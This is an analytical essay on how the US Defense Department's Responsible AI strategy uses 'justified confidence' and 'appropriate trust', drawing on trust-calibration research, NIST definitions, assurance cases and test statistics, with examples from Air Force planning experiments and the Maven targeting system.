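# "Justified confidence" and "appropriate trust" in the US Defense Department's Responsible AI strategy

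## The strategy and the question it raises

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) in June 2022. The Pathway set out how the department would put its ethical principles for artificial intelligence into practice. It named trust as the desired end state and set "justified confidence" as the goal for people who operate AI systems. It did not define that phrase, which can naturally be read as confidence based on adequate evidence. Even with that reading, it is difficult to decide whether a particular officer using a particular system has justified confidence.

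An Air Force planner who must strike certain targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons needs a "course of action", a detailed plan for doing so. The Air Force tried AI tools on this job in a 2025 experiment called DASH-2. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results to reporters, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. A planner with ten such plans doesn't know how many are bad, and the bad ones look much like the good ones. Checking all ten carefully may use up the time the tool saved.

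Rejecting the AI's plans is also risky. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account of the next experiment in the series, Henley reported that 97 percent of the plans from the best AI tools were viable and tactically valid. Human staff took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. These figures come from Air Force public affairs, and the 97 percent applies only to the best tools. If they are accurate, a planner who had learned from DASH-2 to distrust the AI would have discarded better plans than the staff could write. But even at 97 percent, a batch of ten plans would contain at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time, if errors are independent.

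The same decision arises in war, with less room for error. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, uses computer-vision models that find possible targets in satellite or drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a yellow box marks each one on the user's screen, and the user can select a target, see which weapons are nearby and compare the options by measures such as time to strike. In a demonstration described by Al-Monitor (2026), a Pentagon official said that Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had doubled since January, from about 50,000. The department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the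 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day, though it is unclear from this figure how many of them an algorithm had identified first. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, covered a hearing the same month at which witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under human control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene.

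An approval is a useful safeguard only if the person giving it has some grounds for telling a good recommendation from a bad one. The department's phrase seems to refer to those grounds.

### From principles to tasks

The department arrived at the phrase through two earlier documents. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles, based on recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel (*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*). Under these principles AI must be responsible (people exercise judgment and answer for what they develop and use), equitable (the department takes steps against unintended bias), traceable (the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit it), reliable (each capability has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses) and governable (people can switch off a system that misbehaves).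 Staff are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, but the principles don't specify what level is appropriate.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles on 26 May 2021 in the memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. She also added six "foundational tenets", the department's priority areas for carrying out the principles.

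| Tenet | What Hicks called for |
| --- | --- |
| RAI Governance | Oversight and accountability, both across the department and within its parts |
| Warfighter Trust | Training for users, and a framework for testing and monitoring AI |
| AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle | Tools and guidance for managing risk from design through purchase and use |
| Requirements Validation | Responsible AI as part of the formal requirements that new systems must meet |
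| Responsible AI Ecosystem | Work with allies, universities, industry and other agencies |
| AI Workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people with the right skills |

The second tenet matters most here. Hicks wanted the testing framework to combine real-time monitoring, user feedback and "algorithm confidence metrics", and the AI to be both "trusted and trustworthy". An algorithm's confidence is a score that a model gives its own output, such as 0.9 for a vehicle it has detected. It differs from the confidence of the person reading the score, and either can be high when the other is low.

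Hicks also ordered the Pathway, asking for practical actions with timelines and "corresponding metrics (as applicable)". She set a 150-day deadline for the final version, in late October 2021, but signed it about eight months after that. By then the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) had replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which she had put in charge of coordination. CDAO's announcement, *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), called Responsible AI "a journey to trust" and said the journey began in 2018, when Congress told the department to develop ethical and legal policies for AI.

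The 47-page Pathway consists largely of assignments. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 64 "lines of effort," tasks that the department sorted under the six tenets and assigned to named offices. The CDAO writes guidance and policy. The military services and defense agencies carry out most of the tasks and have to find the staff and resources themselves. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*, a press report from the week the Pathway was published, describes some of the tasks. Within six months, the Responsible AI leads in each part of the department were to report any significant barriers to meeting the requirements. Within a year, they were to send the CDAO their best examples of AI use, how systems had failed, and what they had done about the risks.

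An office completes tasks like these by delivering something, usually a report, a process or a piece of guidance. The Pathway sets no test standard, such as a minimum accuracy for a system or a limit on how often an operator may accept a wrong recommendation. The department told GAO that it had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and those GAO examined ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents, so a single standard for all of them would make little sense. But without a test standard, the department could complete every line of effort and still not know whether operators' confidence was justified. To find out, someone would have to examine the operators and the systems together and know what to look for.

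### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean what a person feels about a machine, what the machine deserves, or what the person does with it. Research on automation separates these meanings, and much of it builds on a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness consists of the system's properties, such as competence and reliability, that warrant trust in it.

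Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance on a machine but does not completely determine it. They describe trust using a sequence borrowed from social psychology. A person forms beliefs about a machine from experience and from what others report. Those beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

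Soldiers may rely on an AI system because they are ordered to, whether or not they trust it. A sergeant may think a detection tool is worthless and still act on every alert because the commander has told the unit to use it. An observer who counted how often the sergeant followed the alerts would record heavy reliance and could easily mistake it for trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat well-placed trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user follows an AI prediction. That may do little harm in a laboratory, where volunteers are free to refuse, but in a chain of command the count depends a good deal on obedience.

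### Calibration

Lee and See argue that the right amount of trust is the amount that matches what the system can do, and they call this match calibration. They draw it as a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust equals capability and people use the system appropriately. Above the diagonal is overtrust, where people rely on a machine beyond its abilities. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Below the diagonal, people reject help that would have served them, as some paper mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers. Lee and See called this "distrust". Later papers, including *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*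 (2025), use "undertrust", which is the better word because a person can trust a very good system a fair amount and still trust it less than it merits.

Calibration in this sense can require less trust as well as more, but military organizations often talk about trust as something to increase. In the Air Force account of the third DASH experiment, a lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, began as a skeptic, found that some of the tool's outputs were "about 80% solutions", and came away trusting it more. Henley presents this as progress, and it may well be. But a rise in trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before and did not then become too high, and the account does not compare Nguyen's trust with the tool's performance. The Pathway also raises the question of whether more trust is warranted. The department expected trust to overcome hesitancy and so, in GAO's summary, to speed the adoption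 of AI, and an office that wants faster adoption will tend to count any increase in trust as success.

Trust that is right on average is not enough either, and Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far a person's trust attaches to particular functions or modes rather than to the system as a whole. For example, a detection model might nearly always recognize trucks in desert daylight but do badly in snow. An officer with middling trust in it everywhere would look well calibrated on average, but would trust it too little in the desert and too much in snow. Asking people "How much do you trust the system?" in a survey therefore provides very little evidence that their trust is appropriate. According to *Exploring Trust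 Calibration in XAI* (2026), the important question is whether people's judgments and reliance follow the system's actual capability under the conditions they meet.

Trust can also match a system's capability by luck. Suppose an officer places great trust in a targeting tool because the contractor gave a polished briefing, and the tool happens to be excellent. The officer's trust is calibrated, but few people would call the confidence justified, since the same briefing would have produced the same trust in a poor tool. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* records a stricter criterion from the research literature that excludes this case: trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. The usual way to test for this is to make the system better or worse and see whether users' reliance changes too. If the department meant "justified" seriously, the word requires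 something like this causal link in addition to calibration.

The graph also obscures a practical problem, which is that an evaluator can only say trust equals capability if both are on a common scale. Capability can be a percentage of correct detections, but trust is an attitude, and researchers would have to find a way to elicit it as a percentage. Lee and See are satisfied that researchers can measure trust consistently, but consistent measurement does not establish which questionnaire score is right for a system that is correct nine times in ten.

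### Measurable state or goal

The department already has ways to test what its equipment can do. In developmental testing, engineers test a system while they are still building it, to find faults and check it against its specifications. In operational testing, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions so that evaluators can see whether it helps the users do their job. Engineers can establish much of a system's trustworthiness in developmental tests without soldiers present, but evaluators can observe reliance only when people use the system, so operational testing is the natural place to look for it.

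To measure "justified confidence", the department would need to know how well a system performs a stated task under stated conditions. It would also need a case-by-case record of which outputs operators accepted and which they rejected, ideally with how sure they were. Someone would have to establish afterwards which outputs had been correct, which is easy on a test range and often hard in a war. The department would have to decide in advance how large a gap between confidence and performance it could tolerate, and check that the confidence came from evidence about the system rather than from an order or a good briefing. With all this, an evaluator could tell a commander that a unit lacks justified confidence in a tool, even if the unit had finished its training. Without it, justified confidence could still be a goal that shapes what instructors teach and what engineers build, but no observation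 would ever show that the department had failed to reach it.

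## What the 2022 text says about trust and confidence

The Pathway applies "trust" and "confidence" sometimes to people, sometimes to systems and sometimes to military AI as a whole. The table lists the main passages.

| Wording in the Pathway | What it describes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust as the "desired end state" | The purpose of Responsible AI as a whole | Whose trust, and in which systems |
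| Trust that is "appropriate" to the conditions of deployment | A person's trust in a system in a particular setting | Whether trust should follow the system's performance there, the stakes, or both |
| "Appropriate levels of trust" | Degrees of trust | The scale |
| "Justifiably trusted systems" | Systems, together with people's grounds for trusting them | Which grounds are good enough |
| The description of Warfighter Trust, the second tenet | Training, and a testing framework with monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics and user feedback | How these add up to trust |
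| The goal of that tenet: a "standard level of technological familiarity and proficiency", so that operators achieve justified confidence | What operators know and can do | What the level is, and when confidence is justified |

In military planning, an "end state" is the set of conditions that must hold before a commander can call an objective achieved. The term suggests that the department expected to recognize trust when it had it. Taken literally, the department would reach this end state if every soldier trusted every AI system, including the ones that don't work, which nobody in the department wanted. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, links the "journey to trust" to the safety of the department's systems and their ethical use. The institute was helping CDAO with several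 of the tasks, so the department probably also expected trust to follow from safe systems and ethical conduct.

The word "appropriate" rules out the literal reading. If trust should fit the conditions in which a unit deploys a system, it can be high in one place and low in another, and "levels" implies that it comes in degrees. This is close to Lee and See's calibrated trust, but they match trust to a system's capability, while the department refers to conditions, which could include the stakes as well as how well the system works.

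The Pathway's wording fits two meanings of "trust", and an evaluator who tested for one would fail officers who would pass under the other. Suppose a model that finds vehicles in drone video is right 90 percent of the time over open desert. One officer uses it to decide where to point a second camera, and another uses it to decide where to aim a missile. If trust means how often an officer expects the model to be right, the appropriate level is 90 percent for both, and only the amount of checking should differ. If trust means willingness to act on the output, the officer with the missile should trust the model much less than the officer with the camera.

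"Justifiably trusted systems" is a more demanding phrase than "trusted and trustworthy", which Hicks used in 2021 to describe the AI she wanted. Officers can trust a system that happens to be trustworthy, but to trust it justifiably they need good grounds. The department did not specify what counts as good grounds, which might include a test report, an operator's own experience, or the word of a commander who has read the report.

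The goal of the second tenet, where the department says the most about operators, is odd. Familiarity and proficiency are facts about a person, but whether someone's confidence is justified also depends on the system. An operator could know every menu of a targeting tool and have no idea how often it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Training can teach the error rate only if someone has measured it. The phrase "standard level" also implies that operators need to reach a common level, which the department did not specify. Smith omits the word "standard" when summarizing the goal, writing only that operators gain familiarity and proficiency "to achieve justified confidence in AI capabilities".

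The department seems to treat justified confidence and appropriate trust as much the same thing, but they differ when a system is poor. Suppose a tool is right only half the time. An operator who knows this and checks every output has appropriate trust, which in this case is very little. But the same operator doesn't have justified confidence in the tool, because the evidence doesn't support confidence. Good training could therefore produce appropriate trust in any system, but operators can reach the tenet's stated goal of justified confidence only with systems reliable enough to justify it. Reading "confidence" as whatever degree of confidence the evidence supports, however low, would remove this difference. That reading is sensible, but the department would have needed to write it down. The Pathway's glossary defines "trust" but neither of the two phrases.

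### The glossary entry on trust

The department assembled much of this entry from texts by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement science and technical standards. The first two sentences appear word for word in NIST's Federal Register notice (2021) requesting public comments on a planned framework for managing AI risks. According to the first, developers establish trust by building AI systems that align with society's core values and minimize harm to people and communities. Defining trustworthiness in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways" is still a work in progress, according to the second.

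In the notice, these sentences follow a remark about fostering "public confidence and trust". NIST was writing about AI in fields such as commerce, healthcare and transportation, where the people affected may want to know whose values a system serves. Soldiers have reason to care about that too, but a sonar operator deciding whether a contact is a submarine needs to know how often the software is right about submarines. Knowing that the system is aligned with social values is little help in judging its accuracy.

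The entry then gives two engineering definitions, which follow almost verbatim a draft NIST report on the psychology of trust, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021). The report took them from technical standards. One describes a computer system such that "reliance can be justifiably placed on the service it delivers". The other is an item's "ability to perform as and when required". Both are about the machine, and Stanton and Jensen presented them as definitions of trustworthiness. They treated the user's trust separately, because a system can meet every technical requirement and people may still not trust it. The department put both definitions under the heading "trust", merging two concepts that its source had kept separate. The phrase "justifiably placed" is also the closest the glossary comes to explaining "justified", and it belongs to the same engineering tradition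 as "justified confidence".

Finally, the glossary entry states that there is "currently no method to measure user trust in AI". The strategy has trust as its end state, so by its own account the department had chosen a goal that nobody could yet measure. But the department also planned a library of trust metrics in the same document, so it presumably expected a method to appear.

The sentence probably comes from NIST's *AI User Trust*, the web page for the project that produced the draft, although it does not appear in the March 2025 version of that page. NIST said on the page that it hoped further research would "answer the question of measurement precision regarding user trust". In NIST's press release of May 2021, Stanton, a psychologist, said the issue was whether human trust in AI can be measured at all and, if so, how to measure it well.

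The sentence was too strong even in 2022, because researchers already had ways to measure trust in automation. Stanton and Jensen describe earlier experiments in which operators could report how much they trusted an automated system. Their trust varied sensibly with the system's properties and correlated with how much they used it. A more defensible claim is that nobody at NIST had yet checked whether the existing questionnaires worked for AI.

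NIST has since done this in an online study of federal employees and members of the public, published in 2025 and described in NIST's *Human-Centered SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST has used in place of "AI" since an executive order of September 2026.) Participants imagined using AI systems in various settings and rated their trust on scales that psychologists had developed for automation. The ratings were related to the expected causes and effects of trust mostly as theory predicts. This makes the glossary's sentence out of date, at least for questionnaires. But the study doesn't give the department a measure of appropriate trust, because participants only imagined the systems, so there was no actual performance to compare their trust with.

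### What a formula for user trust leaves out

Stanton and Jensen also proposed an equation for user trust. It shows how hard it would have been for the department to get a usable measure from the work it was drawing on. In simplified notation:

T = U × E × Σ (p × m / r)

T is the user's trust in a system in a given setting. U is that person's general readiness to trust AI, and E is how good the system is to use. Both are between 0 and 1. The sum runs over nine characteristics, including accuracy, reliability and safety. For each one, p is the weight the user gives it (the weights add up to 1), m is its measured value, and r is the risk of the setting on a scale from 1 to 10.

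Their example compares a diagnostic system in a critical care unit with software that recommends songs to a student. Both are 90 percent accurate. Dividing accuracy by risk gives 0.09 for the medical setting, which has a risk of 10, and 0.45 for the music setting, which has a risk of 2. By this measure, people would trust the same system less where its mistakes do more harm, which is presumably part of what the department wanted from trust "appropriate" to the conditions of deployment.

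The numbers can't serve as a standard, however. Because the weights add up to 1 and no measured value exceeds 100 percent, the sum can never be larger than 1/r. At a risk of 10, where most targeting decisions would have to be placed, a flawless system that was pleasant to use would get a trust score of at most 0.1, even from the most trusting user. Stanton and Jensen called the equation illustrative and asked for research to test it, so this limit doesn't refute their claims.

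The equation has a deeper limitation, which would remain even if later experiments fixed the arithmetic. It predicts how much a person *will* trust a system, given that person's temperament and view of the risks, but has no term for how much the person *should* trust it. In the draft, a system's actual trustworthiness matters only insofar as the user perceives it. That is a reasonable way to study the psychology of trust, but the department needed to know whether the perception was correct. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023, about six months after the department published the Pathway.

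### Whose trust

Announcing the Pathway, Hicks said the department had to build confidence with "end-users, warfighters, the American public, and international partners", FCW reported. Commanders belong on the list too, since they decide whether a unit uses a system and under what rules. These groups see very different sides of a system, so trust from each would be evidence of something different.

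Operators see individual outputs. If an analyst learns the next day which alerts were real, the analyst's trust is evidence about the system, and an evaluator can compare it with the record. If nobody tells the analyst, that trust is more likely to reflect the look of the interface and colleagues' opinions of the system. Commanders mostly see summaries, such as test reports or briefings. A commander's decision to put a tool into use shows that someone made a persuasive case for it. It also changes how the unit behaves, because subordinates may then rely on the tool under orders.

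Citizens can't read classified test results, so their trust will depend on how the department behaves, what it discloses and which failures make the news. A poll of that trust would measure the department's reputation, which could improve while a particular targeting tool got worse. The glossary's sentence about society's core values makes the most sense when applied to the public, since citizens can reasonably judge what the department uses AI for even when they can't judge its accuracy.

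Allies fall somewhere in between. They may get technical information that the public doesn't, and they express trust by sharing data or connecting their own systems to American ones. But an ally might do either mainly because it depends on the United States for defense, just as a sergeant may follow a bad tool because of an order.

Only operators' trust can be compared with a system's performance output by output. For the other groups, "appropriate" would need another meaning, such as trust in proportion to the honesty and care with which the department tests its systems. A month after the Pathway was published, CDAO's test team nonetheless put two of the groups together in a fact sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022). The team wrote that continued monitoring of AI systems would help to build "appropriate warfighter and public trust". Monitoring could help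 operators if their units pass on the results. It's less clear how it would make the public's trust appropriate, unless the department published much of what it found.

### Adoption and calibration

The department wanted trust partly because it expected trust to speed the adoption of AI. Stanton and Jensen had the same motive in the NIST draft. They hoped that research on trust would help large parts of the population accept AI. But they warned that showing a system to be trustworthy "won't ensure widespread adoption", since the decision rests with the user.

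This is hard to reconcile with appropriate trust. If the department issued two detection tools, one right 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, soldiers with appropriate trust would rely heavily on the better tool and treat the other as a source of hints, or stop using it. Two officers could both cite the Pathway and judge these results differently. One responsible for calibration would be pleased with both, while one responsible for adoption would report soldiers' low trust in the weaker tool as a failure and might order a campaign to raise it.

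Low trust doesn't always keep people from using a tool, which makes the conflict milder. A tool that is right 60 percent of the time may be worth having if people are right 50 percent of the time without it, provided they check its outputs. But checking uses up time the tool was meant to save. A commander gets the full gain in speed only when operators accept most outputs without much scrutiny, which requires a lot of trust. The pressure to trust a tool will therefore be strongest when operators are too short of time to find out whether they should.

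The department can reasonably reply that testing can both justify trust and increase adoption. Engineers who test a system find and fix its faults, so it deserves more trust. The worst systems fail and never reach a unit. Operators who learn the results then have a sound reason for the confidence that leads them to use the system. If soldiers start out more skeptical than the systems that pass deserve, raising their trust also brings it closer to the right level, and the department could pursue adoption and calibration together.

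How often those conditions hold is an empirical question, and there are reasons for doubt. The test team wrote in CDAO's fact sheet that the complexity of the technology "makes testing all operating conditions impossible", and that many systems and their surroundings will keep changing after the department fields them. Operators will therefore sometimes use a well-tested system in untested conditions, and they may still trust it because it worked well elsewhere. Good test results also don't automatically produce trust, so the department would still have to give users the evidence in a form they believed.

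The reply is weakest when a system the department has already bought does badly in a test. Honest reporting should then lower operators' trust and, as a result, adoption. An officer who accepts that outcome can cite the word "appropriate" in the Pathway, but not the unqualified statement that trust is the desired end state. The department did not say which should take priority.

### The case for leaving the terms open

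In the Pathway, the department rightly rejected "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements". Software that predicts when a truck will need spare parts can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone. An operator who must decide within seconds whether an incoming object is a missile needs a much better system and must know much more precisely how good it is. A single accuracy threshold would be too strict for the trucks or far too lax for the missiles. Fixed rules would also become outdated, since the systems change faster than the department can revise its policies.

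One could defend the missing definitions on the same grounds. If appropriate trust differs between a supply clerk and a missile-defense crew, perhaps each service should define it for itself. The state of the research also supports caution, because NIST had admitted in 2021 that nobody had settled how to define trustworthiness in a testable way. A poor definition in a strategy signed by the deputy secretary might have been hard to remove. Defining justified confidence as the share of soldiers who say they trust their tools, for example, would have been worse than leaving it undefined.

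But the objection to uniform requirements applies to thresholds, and a definition can leave those open. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST borrowed a standard definition of reliability as how well an item does what is required of it, without failing, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The definition is the same for a truck and a missile interceptor, but each user decides what counts as failure, how long the item must run and in what weather. NIST also left the decision to deploy a system to be judged in its particular context. The department could have defined justified confidence in the same way, letting each user specify the task, the conditions and the tolerable gap between an operator's confidence and the system's record.

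The Defense Department also had a model in the Federal Register notice from which the glossary's opening sentences come. In that notice, NIST said its framework should offer a catalog of outcomes instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements" and should also establish "agreed-upon definitions, including that of trust and trustworthiness". NIST saw no conflict between the two. It has more recently taken the same approach to testing, in a 2026 draft that offers organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of AI systems, each built around the concepts the organization wants to measure.

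The department planned for both flexibility and common wording in the Pathway. Smith's summary of the fourth tenet, Requirements Validation, includes a process for writing AI requirements that are "testable, operationally relevant, and reusable". Several programs can share a reusable requirement, with adjustments. If the department thought it could write such requirements for AI systems, it could have tried to write them for users' confidence in those systems too.

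The need for flexibility explains why the Pathway has no universal threshold for trust, but it doesn't explain the missing definitions. The unsettled research is a better reason for omitting them, and it could justify a provisional definition with a revision date, and perhaps waiting a year or two.

The department put off defining "justified confidence," and within weeks it was using the term in two senses. In the Pathway, operators achieve justified confidence. In the July 2022 fact sheet, CDAO's test team said it aimed to provide "justified confidence" that AI systems meet their requirements and support missions ethically. This second sense is confidence in a claim about a system, and testers could provide it before any soldier had used the equipment. Without a definition, the department could report success in the test team's sense while operators still did not know how often their system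 was wrong.

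## Where "justified confidence" comes from

The test team uses the phrase in its older sense. Engineers who build systems that must not fail, such as railway signals or flight controls, call the grounds for relying on them "assurance". ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition of the vocabulary standard 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". By this definition, "justified confidence in the signal" is incomplete without a claim about what the signal is supposed to do, such as never showing green to two trains on the same track.

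According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, people generally need such grounds before they depend on a system, especially if it is complex or new or uses a technology with a history of problems, such as software. The more heavily people depend on the system, the stronger the grounds should be.

### From dependable computers to defense policy

The idea goes back to research on computers that keep working when parts of them fail. In 1982 a researcher named Carter defined a computer's dependability as the trustworthiness and continuity of its service "such that reliance can justifiably be placed on this service". The Pathway's glossary uses very similar wording. In *From Defects to Failures* (1988), Parhami quoted Carter's definition with approval because "justifiably" stressed the need to validate the system. Parhami then proposed defining dependability as "justifiable confidence" that a computer will do what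 its users have specified, correctly and on time.

"Justifiable confidence" is close to the department's "justified confidence", but the difference is important. Confidence in a machine is justifiable if good grounds for it exist, even if nobody knows them, but a person's confidence is justified only if that person has some connection to those grounds.

These researchers also saw that "justifiably" needed a test. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, restated the original definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted". The paper paired this with a criterion that a dependable system must avoid failures more frequent and more severe than its users can accept. Users still have to say what they can accept, but an engineer can then find that a system falls short. The department's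 strategy uses the word "justified", which descends from "justifiably", but doesn't include the criterion.

The phrase became prominent in defense policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the executive branch. Its final report of March 2021 has a chapter titled *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, which built on *Key Considerations*, first published by the commission in July 2020. The commission wrote that the government must develop and field AI "with justified confidence". It warned that if AI systems routinely failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them. This is mostly an argument about adoption, but the commission also kept the engineering sense of the phrase, writing that justified confidence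 requires assurances that systems will perform as intended when they interact with people and other systems.

The department probably took the phrase from the commission, from its own testers, or from both. *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021), a talk from that October, lists assurance cases among the tools that the department and its partners were developing. Pinelis was then head of testing at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and later became CDAO's chief of AI assurance. Civilian agencies drew on the same tradition. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, traces "justified confidence" through MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, to international standards for software assurance.

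By 2024 CDAO's assurance team had made the aim from its 2022 fact sheet its mission. In CDAO's slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, the team promised to "provide stakeholders with justified confidence". It listed soldiers, commanders, program managers, regulators, taxpayers and allies among those stakeholders. The promise leaves out the words "grounds for", which begin the standard's definition. Without them, the team would have to find out what stakeholders think to show that it had kept its promise, because a file of evidence would show only that it had provided grounds.

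The fullest treatment of the phrase is in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee report that advised the Air Force on testing AI. Its third chapter defines justified confidence as the level of certainty or reliability that testers can assign to a system's outputs based on direct evidence from design and operational tests, which is close to the standard's definition. The next sentence, though, describes it as how well a system can be expected to "justify its decisions or predictions", which is about explanation. A detector could have an excellent test record and be unable to explain any of its outputs. Further on, the report describes justified confidence as something that users gain over time and must keep adjusting.

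The committee recognized some of this variety, saying that the term means different things at different levels. Testers set conditions for releasing a system. Users care less about controlled tests than about whether the system works in the field and what happens when it fails. Senior officials want to know the possible consequences before they approve a weapon. The committee also expected that continued good performance on low-risk tasks would give users more confidence when the risks are higher. This is psychologically plausible, but such confidence is justified only if the two tasks are alike in whatever makes the system fail. For example, a detector that counts trucks perfectly at a friendly depot may still miss trucks an enemy is hiding.

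### An assurance case for a vehicle detector

Engineers use an assurance case to set out the grounds for confidence. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. In a companion to the vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) list the components of an assurance case as context, evidence, claims, inferences and arguments. Suppose an Army unit wants to use a model in a desert region during the summer to find trucks in drone video.

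The developers have to start with a claim that could turn out to be false, and "the detector finds trucks" is too vague for that. The standard requires a clearly defined property, with limits on its value, the uncertainty, how long the claim applies and the conditions. The developers might claim that from June through August, in daylight and clear air, the detector misses at most 1 percent of trucks standing in the open in this region. They would need a separate claim about false alarms, because a detector that marked every object as a truck would never miss one.

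The context specifies the assumptions behind the claim, including the model version, the camera, the drone's altitude and what counts as a truck. It also covers how people will use the output. If the unit uses the detector to declare a road clear, missing even 1 percent of trucks could get people killed. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the department in which developers write their claims only after documenting the operating environment, foreseeable misuse and the interactions between people and the AI.

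The next part is the argument for why the evidence bears on the claim. Here, the argument might be that the miss rate in the test is a good guide to the miss rate in the field because the trucks and terrain in the test resemble those the unit will meet, the people who recorded the trucks' locations made few mistakes, and the training data included none of the test images. A bare test report would give only the miss rate, and readers would have to assume that these conditions held.

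For evidence, the developers could place 299 trucks at known positions on different days, fly the drone over them and record what the detector found. They would also need records showing that none of the test images had been used in training. CDAO's assurance team warned testers that they would "almost certainly get it wrong the first time" when dividing data between training and testing.

Some doubt remains after all this, because the enemy may paint its trucks or cover them with nets, sand may scratch the lens, or someone may design a pattern that fools the model. Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is free of risk and have officials judge whether the remaining risks are tolerable. Recording these doubts is useful because a commander who reads that nobody tested the detector in dust can forbid its use in dust storms.

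The standard requires a "sound" argument, meaning a valid one whose premises are all true. Reviewers cannot hold arguments to this standard in practice, because they cannot confirm a premise about, for example, how an enemy will hide its trucks next month. When they accept a case, it means they found no premise they were willing to reject. Developers who want their system approved also have a reason to leave out awkward doubts, so the reliability of the review depends heavily on who the reviewers are.

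Kapusta and colleagues, who work at CDAO, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, define assurance as grounds for "sufficient" rather than "justified" confidence. They call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in its main claim and have accepted the case for it. This has a practical advantage, because acceptance leaves a record. But "sufficient" doesn't imply, as "justified" did, that stakeholders could be confident without good reason. Stakeholders can be satisfied too easily, and under the framework each program decides what levels of performance and risk are acceptable.

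### Three meanings of "confidence"

A test report on the detector might state a result "at 95% confidence", the operator's screen might show 0.95 next to a truck, and the operator might feel 95 percent sure that the truck is real. These numbers measure different things, and agreement among them would be a coincidence.

The confidence in the test report is statistical. Suppose the detector misses a fraction p of all trucks, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it finds every truck in n trials is

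(1 − p)ⁿ

If the miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of 299 trials without a miss would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. A higher miss rate would make such a run even less likely. So testers who see no misses in 299 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 percent. With 298 trials they would fall just short. The 95 percent refers to the reliability of the test, which a detector with a true miss rate above 1 percent would pass less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the detector is right 95 percent of the time, or that any particular detection has a 95 percent chance of being correct.

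To support a miss rate of at most 0.1 percent, testers need about 2,995 trials without a miss, ten times as many as for a limit of 1 percent. If they had planned to allow for one miss, they would need 473 trials to support the 1 percent limit. If they plan for no misses and then see one, they can't keep testing until the results meet the limit, because that gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

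Independence is also easy to lose. If the drone films one truck 299 times in a single afternoon, the testers learn very little about other trucks.

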